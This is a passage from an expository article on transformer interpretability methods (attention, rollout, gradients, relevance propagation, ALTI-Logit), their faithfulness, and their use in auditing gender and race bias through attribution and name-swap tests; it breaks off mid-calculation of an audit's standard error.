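# Transformer-specific interpretability of language models: what it can and cannot explain

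## What it means to explain a transformer language model

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To generate a reply, software picks one piece using those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the model's parameters, often more than a hundred billion numbers, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the resulting distance between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

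Interpretability researchers try to close that gap. Some methods treat the model as a closed box and vary the input. Others work with the transformer's internal parts, and judging what those methods can explain requires knowing what the parts do.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network, which takes a text and produces probabilities for the next token. The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The panel interviewed Maria for the post and decided that", and "Maria" is one token.

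Each token corresponds to one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, $d$ is 2,880 (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). At this stage, the vector for "that" contains no information about Maria.

Everything until the final prediction consists of additions to these vectors. The network is a stack of layers, and every position in the text has its own running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, with $h_0$ for the embeddings. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each adds its output to the sum:

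$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(h'_{\ell+1}), \qquad h'_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell).$$

The MLP therefore works on the sum after the attention block has changed it. Each part's activations are the numbers it produces while processing a particular text.

An attention block consists of attention heads that run side by side, 64 of them per layer in gpt-oss. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. To do so it first computes how much weight each position gets. It multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to obtain a "query" $q_i$, multiplies every vector up to and including the current one by another learned matrix to obtain "keys" $k_j$, and compares them:

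$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output at position } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j .$$

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is a weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by another learned matrix, $W_{OV}$. In the example, a head at the position of "that" might give most of its weight to "Maria" and bring over some information about the name. The weights $a_{ij}$ show where that information came from. Its content depends on $W_{OV}$ and the vector at "Maria", so a picture of the attention weights doesn't show it.

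The MLP handles each position separately. It computes $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h')$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this formula, in which $W_{\text{in}}$ holds a large set of pattern detectors and $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the vector that each detector adds to the stream when its pattern is present. In gpt-oss, 128 or 32 smaller "expert" networks replace the MLP, and a router scores the experts for each token.

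The MLPs process each position separately, so the name can affect a prediction several words later only through attention heads. In gpt-oss, alternate attention blocks are limited to a window of 128 tokens. Information about a name at the top of a long letter can therefore reach the end only through the blocks without that limit, or by relay through positions in between.

After the last layer, $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the final position's vector, $h_L$, to one score for each vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits, $z = W_U h_L$, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. If "she" has a logit of 3 and "he" a logit of 1, "she" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "he".

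Because $h_L$ is a sum and $W_U$ is linear, the logits are a sum as well:

$$z = W_U h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_U\,\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Ferrando and colleagues treat this decomposition as important because it lets a researcher compute how much each head and each MLP contributed directly to the logit of "she". If one head accounts for the whole difference of 2 between the pronouns' logits, removing its term from the sum would make "she" and "he" equally likely. Removing the head from the model might have quite a different effect, because later layers take its output as part of their input and would then compute different values, an indirect contribution that the decomposition does not measure.

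The formulas also simplify real models, which rescale the vectors before each block. Barez and colleagues leave this step, called normalization, out of their notation on the ground that for a fixed input it roughly amounts to reweighting the contributions. The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) depart from the formulas more seriously. They replace the single running sum with several parallel streams and mix these through learned matrices between layers. *DeepSeek-V4* presents this as a way to stabilise signals as they pass through the network. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most existing interpretability techniques assume one residual stream and do not carry over directly to such designs. A "transformer-specific" technique may therefore apply only to transformers from a certain period.

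### Model-agnostic and transformer-specific methods

A strictly model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, including one available only through a commercial interface. One example is deleting a word from the prompt and recording how the next-token probabilities change. A transformer-specific method uses the architecture and the internal values. It might measure what one attention head adds to the residual stream, or replace that contribution with another and rerun the later layers. This requires access to activations, and often the ability to alter them, which users of a closed model usually lack.

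*Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial at the March 2024 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, presents the argument for methods specific to transformers. It observes that researchers had carried over techniques from earlier neural networks, including occlusion (hiding parts of the input), gradient attribution (computing how sensitive the output is to each input) and probing (training a small classifier to predict some property of the text from the activations). Their results disagreed notably and were not stable across domains. Mohebbi and colleagues call these techniques model-agnostic, meaning that none of them depends on the network being a transformer. The term is loose, since probes and gradients need access to the inside of the network.

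Transformer-specific interpretability methods are built around layers, heads, token positions and the residual stream. Some measure "context mixing", which is how much the vector at one position draws on the tokens at others. Others intervene on components to find a subnetwork responsible for a particular task.

Disagreement among the older methods is good evidence that some of them mislead, but it doesn't show that the newer ones are right. Ferrando and colleagues report that by 2024 researchers generally regarded raw attention weights as an unreliable account of what the model does. This is a reason for caution, because attention weights are the most transformer-specific part of the model and were the obvious explanation to try. Using the architecture gives researchers access to the model's intermediate steps, but each method still needs to be tested to see whether it describes those steps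 correctly.

### Outcome explanations and computational explanations

Two small programs can multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12 in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table of all 144 products. The other uses repeated addition, so given 7 and 8, it starts from zero and adds 8 seven times. Both programs return the same product for every pair of numbers, so we can't tell them apart even with a complete list of their inputs and outputs.

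An outcome explanation states which inputs an output depended on. Suppose one program multiplies 7 by 8 through repeated addition and another looks up the answer in a table. Their outcome explanations are identical, because in both programs the result depends on the 7 and the 8, and changing either one changes it. For some purposes that is enough. A computational explanation also states the intermediate steps between input and output. The adding program passes through 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 before reaching 56, while the lookup program has no running total. If someone changes the adding program's total from 24 to 25 after the third addition, it returns 57.

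The difference matters once the input leaves the tested range. Given 13 times 13, the adding program returns 169 and the lookup program fails, and no one could have predicted this from the 144 correct answers. Barez and colleagues make the same point about language models. Of two models that behave identically on a test, one may rely on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses sorting algorithms to argue against a criterion from the literature under which any two models with the same outputs must receive the same explanation. Several well-known algorithms put a list in the same order by entirely different steps, so it would be odd to require one explanation for all of them. The criterion suits outcome explanations, but it would rule out correct computational explanations when two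 models reach the same outputs in different ways.

In one sense, anyone with a transformer's weights can explain its output computationally by recording every multiplication and addition in the forward pass. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this trace the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network returns this output for this input. But the trace is so large that it is nearly useless. For a 500-token prompt, the residual stream of gpt-oss after a single layer holds 1.44 million numbers. Researchers want a shorter account in terms of properties a person can recognise, but any shortening can omit or distort something that matters.

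The hope that a shorter account exists rests on one view of what training produces. In this view, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes, a network's parameters implement algorithms that transform the input through a series of steps, and different parts of the network learn different steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that seeks computational explanations, either take the network apart and ask what each component does, or start from a concept and search for components that correspond to it. Their explanations are built mainly from features, which are patterns in the activations that each stand for one property of the text, and circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. If a model's behaviour on some task has no compact algorithm behind it, a method may still return something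 that looks like one.

### Faithfulness and the evidence for it

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that neither guarantees the other. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no one would find it plausible. If people were asked which words they would rely on for the task, and their answers were presented as an explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

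Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and a 2020 experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, described by Lyu and colleagues, shows why. Pruthi's team trained a model to put very little attention weight on gendered words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who read the attention weights as an explanation would have concluded that the model ignored gender. The experiment shows that a biased model can have an explanation that looks unbiased. It does not show how often attention weights mislead by accident, because the team made them misleading on purpose.

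Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Lyu and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, argue that human judgement cannot measure it, because people do not know how the model reached its answer and would not need the explanation if they did. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as checking whether an explanation changes when they randomise the model's weights, as it should, or whether it lets an observer predict the model's output on new inputs. Randomisation tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, and different tests often give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, which each have their own assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models.

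The evidence for an explanation can be correlational or causal. Suppose a probe can predict from the activations at some layer whether the applicant in a text is a woman. This is correlational evidence, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which language models encoded grammatical properties, such as tense and number, that were irrelevant to the task. Similarly, the adding program might keep a log of its running totals, and changing an entry in the log would not change the product. To get causal evidence, a researcher changes an activation while holding the input fixed and observes whether the output changes.

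Barez and colleagues stress that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that one has identified the mechanism behind it. Altering the running total would change the product, but so would altering almost anything else in the program.

### If only the applicant's name changes

Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise job applications, and two applications differ only in the applicant's name. An outcome explanation describes whether the generated text changes with the name, and a computational explanation describes the internal steps that produce any change.

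Developers had reasons to ask for explanations of language models before most of the current methods existed. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) wrote *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, while the European Union was settling its AI Act. One of their examples is software that classifies applicants' documents and extracts information from them, and they take it as obvious that such software must be fair. Foundation models, their term for large general-purpose models, learn from data that no one has fully checked and pick up some of its imbalances. Mock and colleagues cite anti-Muslim completions from GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly men when asked for a "CEO" before OpenAI took countermeasures.

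Although the makers of the models filter and retrain, Mock and colleagues hold that the developer of an application must still test it for fairness. A foundation model serves an open-ended number of tasks, so no one can gather enough evidence that it is trustworthy in general. Asking the model for its reasons is a weak substitute for testing, because its account of its own output is another output and can contain the same errors. The white paper lists "invented justifications" among the risks. The tests it recommends are public benchmarks and test cases that developers build for the application, and they mostly measure behaviour.

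Software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two summaries can differ even when the prompts are identical. A sound comparison therefore uses the probabilities or many samples, rather than one pair of texts. Some differences are also harmless. A summary of Maria's application should contain her name and may contain "she", but a change in the description of her experience would be a concern. Making the question precise therefore requires a formal definition of independence from a protected attribute, such as gender, race or religion.

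If a model assesses two applications differently when only the name differs, its output can depend on the name, but finding no difference in a thousand such pairs does not rule out a difference in others. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, and they count proving absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis. It is far from clear whether mechanistic analysis can provide that proof. They acknowledge that its explanations are often incomplete, because an analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Finding one pathway can help someone repair a known bias, but showing that the output does not depend on the name requires finding every pathway.

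The length of the text adds to the difficulty. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one specific token. A summary has hundreds of tokens. If the name changes an early adjective from "confident" to "pleasant", every later token depends on both the name and that adjective, so an explanation of any one token covers only part of how the name affects the summary.

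## Studies that credit the output to input words

Input attribution scores each word of a prompt for its contribution to one particular output. For example, if a model's summary of Maria's application calls her "pleasant", input attribution can score how much each word in the prompt, including "Maria", contributed to that description. This suits fairness questions, because anyone with a list of fairness-relevant words can look up their scores. The reliability of the scores depends on the method used to compute them.

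### Attention weights and the dispute over them

The attribution method that takes the least computation is to read the attention weights directly. A researcher averages the last layer's weights over its heads and reports the row for the final position, where the model predicts the next token. The numbers in that row sum to one, so they look like each input token's share of responsibility for the prediction.

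Jain and Wallace disputed this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). For tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering, they trained recurrent networks (an older design that reads a text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights mostly correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Then they kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the prediction, and a search could usually find very different weights that led to almost the same output, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for the prediction.

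Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention parameters together with all its others, so weights found by a search on one example may not belong to any model that training could produce. They therefore trained complete adversarial models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. They then passed the weights from both kinds of model to a simpler network that handles each word separately. The original weights helped that network more than the adversarial ones did, which suggests that they carry information about which words matter for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also forced the weights to be uniform and found that accuracy hardly fell on some of the datasets, which would explain why shuffling the weights had little effect there.

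The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can be informative and argued that whether this counts as explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation. They did not show that the weights faithfully describe any given prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) treats attention as the standard example of a component that people call interpretable by design but that still needs checking, so this part of the original criticism survives.

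There are two more reasons to doubt attention weights in a transformer. The weights leave out the effect of $W_{OV}$, so a position with a weight of 0.5 may add almost nothing to the residual stream. And after the first layer, $h_j$ no longer represents word $j$ alone, because earlier heads have mixed other words into it.

### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout to deal with this mixing. For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $A_\ell$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. The residual stream also carries each position's old vector forward, so rollout averages the matrix with the identity to get $\hat A_\ell = \tfrac12(A_\ell + I)$. Multiplying these matrices across layers, $\hat A_L \cdots \hat A_1$, gives each input word's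 share in each final vector.

Take a text of two tokens and a model of two layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0). Suppose the second token's row is (0.6, 0.4) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity and multiplying gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.37&0.63\end{pmatrix}.$$

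The first token gets 0.37 of the credit at the second position, compared with 0.2 under the last layer's raw weights. Of that 0.37, 0.1 arrives in layer 2. The other 0.27, or $0.9 \times 0.3$, comes from what was already in the second token's vector after layer 1.

Rollout corrects one fault of raw attention but keeps others. It still leaves out $W_{OV}$ and the MLPs, and its equal split between attention and the old vector is a convention rather than something measured in the model. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show that a word made an output less likely. The scores also don't depend on the output. Rollout is therefore a poor tool for questions about gender, because it gives the same scores for why the model wrote "she" as for why it gave any probability to "he".

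### Gradients, and why a zero score proves little

Gradient methods start from a specific output, such as the logit $z_w$ of the word "she". The gradient $\partial z_w / \partial x_s$ is a vector that shows how fast this logit changes with each number in the embedding $x_s$ of input word $s$. To get a single score, researchers take either the vector's length or its dot product with the embedding, $x_s \cdot \partial z_w/\partial x_s$, which is called "gradient × input".

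A gradient describes only very small changes, though. Let $x$ stand for the strength of some gender cue in a text, let ReLU be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and suppose the model's score for some word is

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

At $x = 2$ the score is 1 and the gradient is zero, because $f$ is flat everywhere above $x = 1$. Gradient × input is therefore zero too. But removing the cue, by moving $x$ to 0, lowers $f$ from 1 to 0, so the method gives no credit to a word that the output depends on entirely.

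Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, repairs this case. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often an embedding of zeros, to its actual value, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

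Integrated gradients can miss unfair treatment of a name because the method compares the name with a blank, while a fairness question usually compares it with another name. Suppose "Maria" corresponds to $x = 1$, a blank to 0 and "Thomas" to −1, and the model computes $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For Maria's application, the gradient, the integrated gradient and occlusion, which blanks out the word, all give zero. Yet replacing "Maria" with "Thomas" changes the output from 0 to 1. Impossibility theorems for attribution extend the problem to whole classes of methods. In a fairness check, a low score on a name means that one kind of change had little effect on the output, and someone still has to ask whether it was the relevant kind.

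### Dividing the output among the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a unit's value of 4, and the unit's relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of the input words add up to the output score.

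Attention blocks make relevance harder to assign because their output is a product of attention weights and value vectors, both of which depend on the input. Ali and colleagues (2022) treated the weights as constants, so that all relevance flows through the vectors. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors and carries the weights' share back through the softmax. It can therefore credit a name for changing where a head attends, as well as for the information the head picks up there. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) applies AttnLRP to find out which parts of a long prompt matter when a language model designs optimisation algorithms.

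Rollout and relevance propagation can credit the same prediction to quite different input words. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) applied both methods to 16 transformers in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, and they cite a finding by Ali and colleagues that the words the two methods select are frequently uncorrelated. The result of an audit therefore depends partly on which method the auditor uses.

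*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, a method for language models that makes the fullest use of the transformer's structure. It relies on the logits being a sum. Within each attention block, every position $j$ contributes a vector $T_j$ to the final position's residual stream. This vector combines the weighted, transformed vectors of all heads and takes normalization into account. Multiplying $T_j$ by the unembedding column $U_w$ gives the amount it adds to the logit of word $w$. The logit lens applies the same projection to whole intermediate states.

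The vector at position $j$ already mixes information from several input words, so a second step divides its contribution among them, using a product of layer matrices as in rollout. The entries of these matrices are estimates of how much each vector contributed to the block's output, rather than attention weights. In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets $10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$ logits. Summing over the layers gives the word's total. To explain why a model chose one word over another, such as "she" over "he", Ferrando and colleagues subtract each input word's contribution to the second logit from its contribution to the first.

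The tests of ALTI-Logit used sentence pairs in which grammar determines which word should decide the prediction. In "Karla could listen to herself/himself", that word is "Karla". On GPT-2 models of several sizes and on small OPT and BLOOM models, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version without the mixing step ranked the deciding word higher by score than gradient and erasure methods did. The mixing step helped most when the deciding word was far from the prediction.

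Grammar shows which word ought to matter, but a model might choose the right verb form in another way. For this reason, Ferrando and colleagues dropped two sets of sentences in which a quantifier such as "many" could also have revealed whether the verb should be singular or plural. The test is still closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. ALTI-Logit also assigns only the attention blocks' direct logit contributions to words. MLPs add logits too, and if an MLP turns information about Maria's name into a preference for "pleasant", ALTI-Logit doesn't credit those logits to any word.

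### Comparisons on newer models

Raw attention, rollout and integrated gradients now serve mostly as baselines for newer methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests all three on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and reports a large lead for its own method on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still runs gradient × input and occlusion on six language models. Papers that propose a method nearly always find that it does well, so a comparison is more useful if it also examines how the methods are scored.

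Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test of faithfulness. The test keeps each input word with a probability equal to its attribution score, blanks out the rest and measures how well the model preserves its output. A method that assigns higher scores keeps more words and so does better, however it ranks them. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, which beat integrated gradients, which kept 18 and got 0.089.

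Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, then repeated the comparison on Llama and Mistral-7B, over five datasets that included open-ended generation. No method was clearly best at finding words that suffice for the output. For one of the two models, integrated gradients averaged 0.504, raw attention 0.493 and random scores 0.427. The reverse test removes the high-scoring words and measures how much the output changes. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on this test for both models. For one of them, integrated gradients only tied with random scores, at 0.499, and plain gradients did slightly worse.

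In the curves Huang and Chan show, the methods beat random scores only once more than about half of the words were kept or removed. They can't say whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly. Either way, this is the most important detail for fairness work, because people look at the few highest-scoring words, and that part of the ranking has the least support. The experiment is also limited because blanked-out embeddings are unlike any text the model saw in training.

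### Attributions as detectors of bias

An attribution might rank words imperfectly and still help someone find biased predictions. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) created a clear case of bias. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer that classifies text, to recognise five medical occupations from short biographies in which all the nurses and psychologists were women and all the surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. Almost all the models, including most of those trained with a method for reducing bias, scored 0 out of 100 on male nurses and between 15 and 49 on female surgeons.

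Relevance propagation showed the same bias. Words such as "she" and "her" had high positive scores for female nurses, and "he" had a negative score for male ones. The exception was a model trained on texts with neutral pronouns, titles and names, which scored above 60 on both groups. So attribution can reveal a very strong bias, although in this case the error rates had already done so.

*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software library for attributing generated text, examines how a Turkish-to-English translation model chooses pronouns. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". Given sentences of the form "O is a nurse" for 49 occupations, the model chose "she" in only 5. The paper then tests whether the occupation word's attribution score, when the model produced the pronoun, correlates with how far the occupation's US workforce departs from an even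 split between men and women. The rank correlation was 0.25 for gradients and 0.09 for integrated gradients, and the second was not statistically significant. The strongest correlation in the study, with an absolute value of 0.44, did not use attribution. It was between the share of women in each occupation and the difference between the model's probabilities for "she" and "he".

The largest study of the question is by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They tested 16 variants of attribution on models that detect hate speech: two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The comments came from two public datasets and mentioned race, gender or religion without slurs. For each comment $x$ about group $g$, the team replaced the identity words with those of every other group $g'$ in the set $G$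 and measured the change in $f$, the probability of the model's original verdict:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right| .$$

They then checked whether this "individual unfairness" was higher where the identity words had larger attribution scores. (With three religions the measure can miss a bias, because a rise for one replacement and an equal fall for the other cancel out.)

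Several methods passed testing, including occlusion and the length of the gradient vector. One test split 4,000 race-related predictions by Alibaba's Qwen3-4B in half by gradient length at the identity words. Swapping the identity group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with longer gradients and 0.09 points in the other half. Variants that average the gradient's entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel, did much worse than those that use its length.

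This is the best evidence that attributions can find biased predictions. It supports using them to decide which cases to examine first, but not assuming the rest are unbiased. An average shift of 0.09 points over 2,000 predictions could include three that each shift by 60 points. Falling in the flagged half also had a correlation of only 0.194 with measured unfairness, which left most of the variation in unfairness unexplained.

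The scores may also reflect something more general than reliance on identity. When a model's prediction is uncertain, almost any change to the text shifts its probabilities, and the gradient of the probability is large at every word. Wang and colleagues report that raw scores worked better than scores normalized within each comment, which supports this reading but doesn't establish it. They also found that a method's success at detecting bias did not depend on how well it did on the usual tests of faithfulness.

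Attributions failed at the next task, choosing the fairest of several models. The study ranked models by how strongly they relied on identity words in a validation set, then compared this ranking with one based on measuring unfairness directly, by swapping the identity words in the same set. No attribution method consistently matched the direct measurement, which ranked the language models perfectly and often needed less time or memory. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B, and integrated gradients needed about 102 gigabytes of memory where a plain gradient needed 20. Both approaches require a list of identity words, and someone who has the list can usually do the swap. In principle, attributions have an advantage with words that nobody thought to list, but the study looked only at scores for listed words. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes a rival method, gives some reason to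 doubt this advantage. It found that integrated gradients concentrated on a narrow set of toxic keywords in a hate-speech dataset and missed words that mattered because of their context.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the attribution scores of identity words. The penalty made the models fairer by several measures but made some of the detectors less reliable, especially the attention-based ones when the penalty itself used attention. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient length kept working. A developer who trains a model to have low scores on names should therefore not use those scores as evidence that names don't affect its output.

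### One number per word

Sarti and colleagues describe a case that shows how little a word's score reveals about how the model used the word. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn" ("his") instead of "haar" ("her"). In the gradient × input scores for "zijn", the English word "her" scored highest, at 0.21, so the scores credit a masculine pronoun to a feminine one. The model may have used "her" to determine that a possessive was needed and taken the gender from "leraar", the masculine word for "teacher" that it had just written, which scored 0.13. Other explanations also fit the scores.

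When a model generates text, each new token has its own row of scores, covering the prompt and everything the model has written so far. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links these rows into a graph over whole sentences, using arithmetic that resembles rollout. Suppose "Maria" scores 0.05 for a late word in the summary and 0.3 for an earlier adjective, which itself scores 0.2 for the late word. The name's share then rises from 0.05 to $0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.11$. Wang and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study because the scores for a verdict fell mainly on the model's own intermediate text rather than on the comment. In those models, a low direct score for an identity word would not have shown that the word had little influence.

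These graphs and nearly all the methods above trace influence from one piece of text to another. They use attention weights, gradients and residual vectors to show which words the output depended on, which is an outcome explanation. ALTI-Logit goes somewhat further. Its totals are sums over layers, so a researcher can see in which layer the name began to push the output towards "she". But it gives only the size of the name's effect on the logits at each layer, and does not show whether the vector that caused the effect represented the applicant's gender, her nationality or just the presence of a name.

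## Experiments that swap fairness-relevant words, and the reasons models give

Wang and colleagues judged attribution scores by what happened when they swapped the identity words. An auditor can also run the swap without the scores, as a model-agnostic test. It is hard to say what the two outputs should have in common, and to know what to conclude when they look alike.

### Counterfactual fairness as a formula

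Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva gave the usual definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which concerns models that make predictions about people. Let $A$ be a protected attribute, $Z$ the other known facts about a person, and $\hat Y_a$ the prediction if $A$ had been $a$. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every context $z$, every outcome $o$ and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$,

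$$\Pr(\hat Y_a = o \mid Z=z, A=a) = \Pr(\hat Y_{a'} = o \mid Z=z, A=a).$$

Both sides are about the same person, who in fact has attribute $a$. The right-hand side describes what the model would have predicted if this person's attribute had been $a'$. Working that out requires a causal model, because some of the other facts might then have been different too.

Suppose a firm rejects anyone with less than five years of unbroken experience, and women in this line of work lose two years to career breaks. A woman who started six years ago has four unbroken years, so the firm rejects her. If she had been a man, she would have had six years and passed. The rule is not counterfactually fair, although it does not mention gender.

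Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, adapt the definition to generated text. They fill a template $T$ with the same content $C$ and two different values of the attribute, which gives the prompts $x = T(C,a)$ and $x' = T(C,a')$. To allow for harmless differences, such as the applicant's name in a summary, they write $H(Y)$ for what matters in a response $Y$, namely its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, and require for every such behaviour $h$ that

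$$p_\theta(H(Y)=h \mid x) \approx p_\theta(H(Y)=h \mid x'),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution over responses. As Demir and colleagues acknowledge, $H$ has no general form for open-ended text. Every experiment has to replace it with something measurable, such as a yes-or-no decision or a similarity score. The sign "≈" also leaves open how much difference is acceptable.

Some responses should change with the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender, and labelled 1,737 as needing the same response. In 379 pairs, the right answer depends on the attribute, as when someone asks for notable female filmmakers. For the other 466, the responses could acceptably be the same or different. These labels are moral judgements as much as technical ones, and a different panel might label some pairs differently.

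### Why a name is only a proxy

Demir and colleagues keep $C$ fixed, whereas under Kusner's definition the consequences of the attribute can change with it. In the hiring example, replacing the woman's name with a man's doesn't change the four unbroken years, and the firm rejects both versions. The swap shows no dependence on gender, even though the rule violates Kusner's definition. A name swap measures, at best, the direct effect of an attribute, which Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, distinguish from an indirect effect that passes through other facts, such as education or work history.

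Swapping names may not isolate the effect of gender, because replacing "Maria" with "Thomas" can also change the applicant's apparent nationality, class and religion. Vohra and Ravikiran concede in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) that names have socioeconomic connotations which their experiment can't separate from race. They also didn't measure whether each model recognised the race that a name was meant to signal. A difference in a model's output between two names may therefore be unrelated to the attribute under study, and a lack of difference may mean that the model missed the cue.

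Removing names doesn't remove the attribute either, so a model could ignore every name and still treat the groups differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and another in which the prose of résumés revealed demographic identity even after identifying details were removed.

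### How large a difference an audit can detect

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 independent applications with men's names and 1,000 with women's, and the model selects 52% of the men and 49% of the women. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times 0.48}{1000}+\frac{0.49\times 0.51}{1000}}\approx 0.0224,$$

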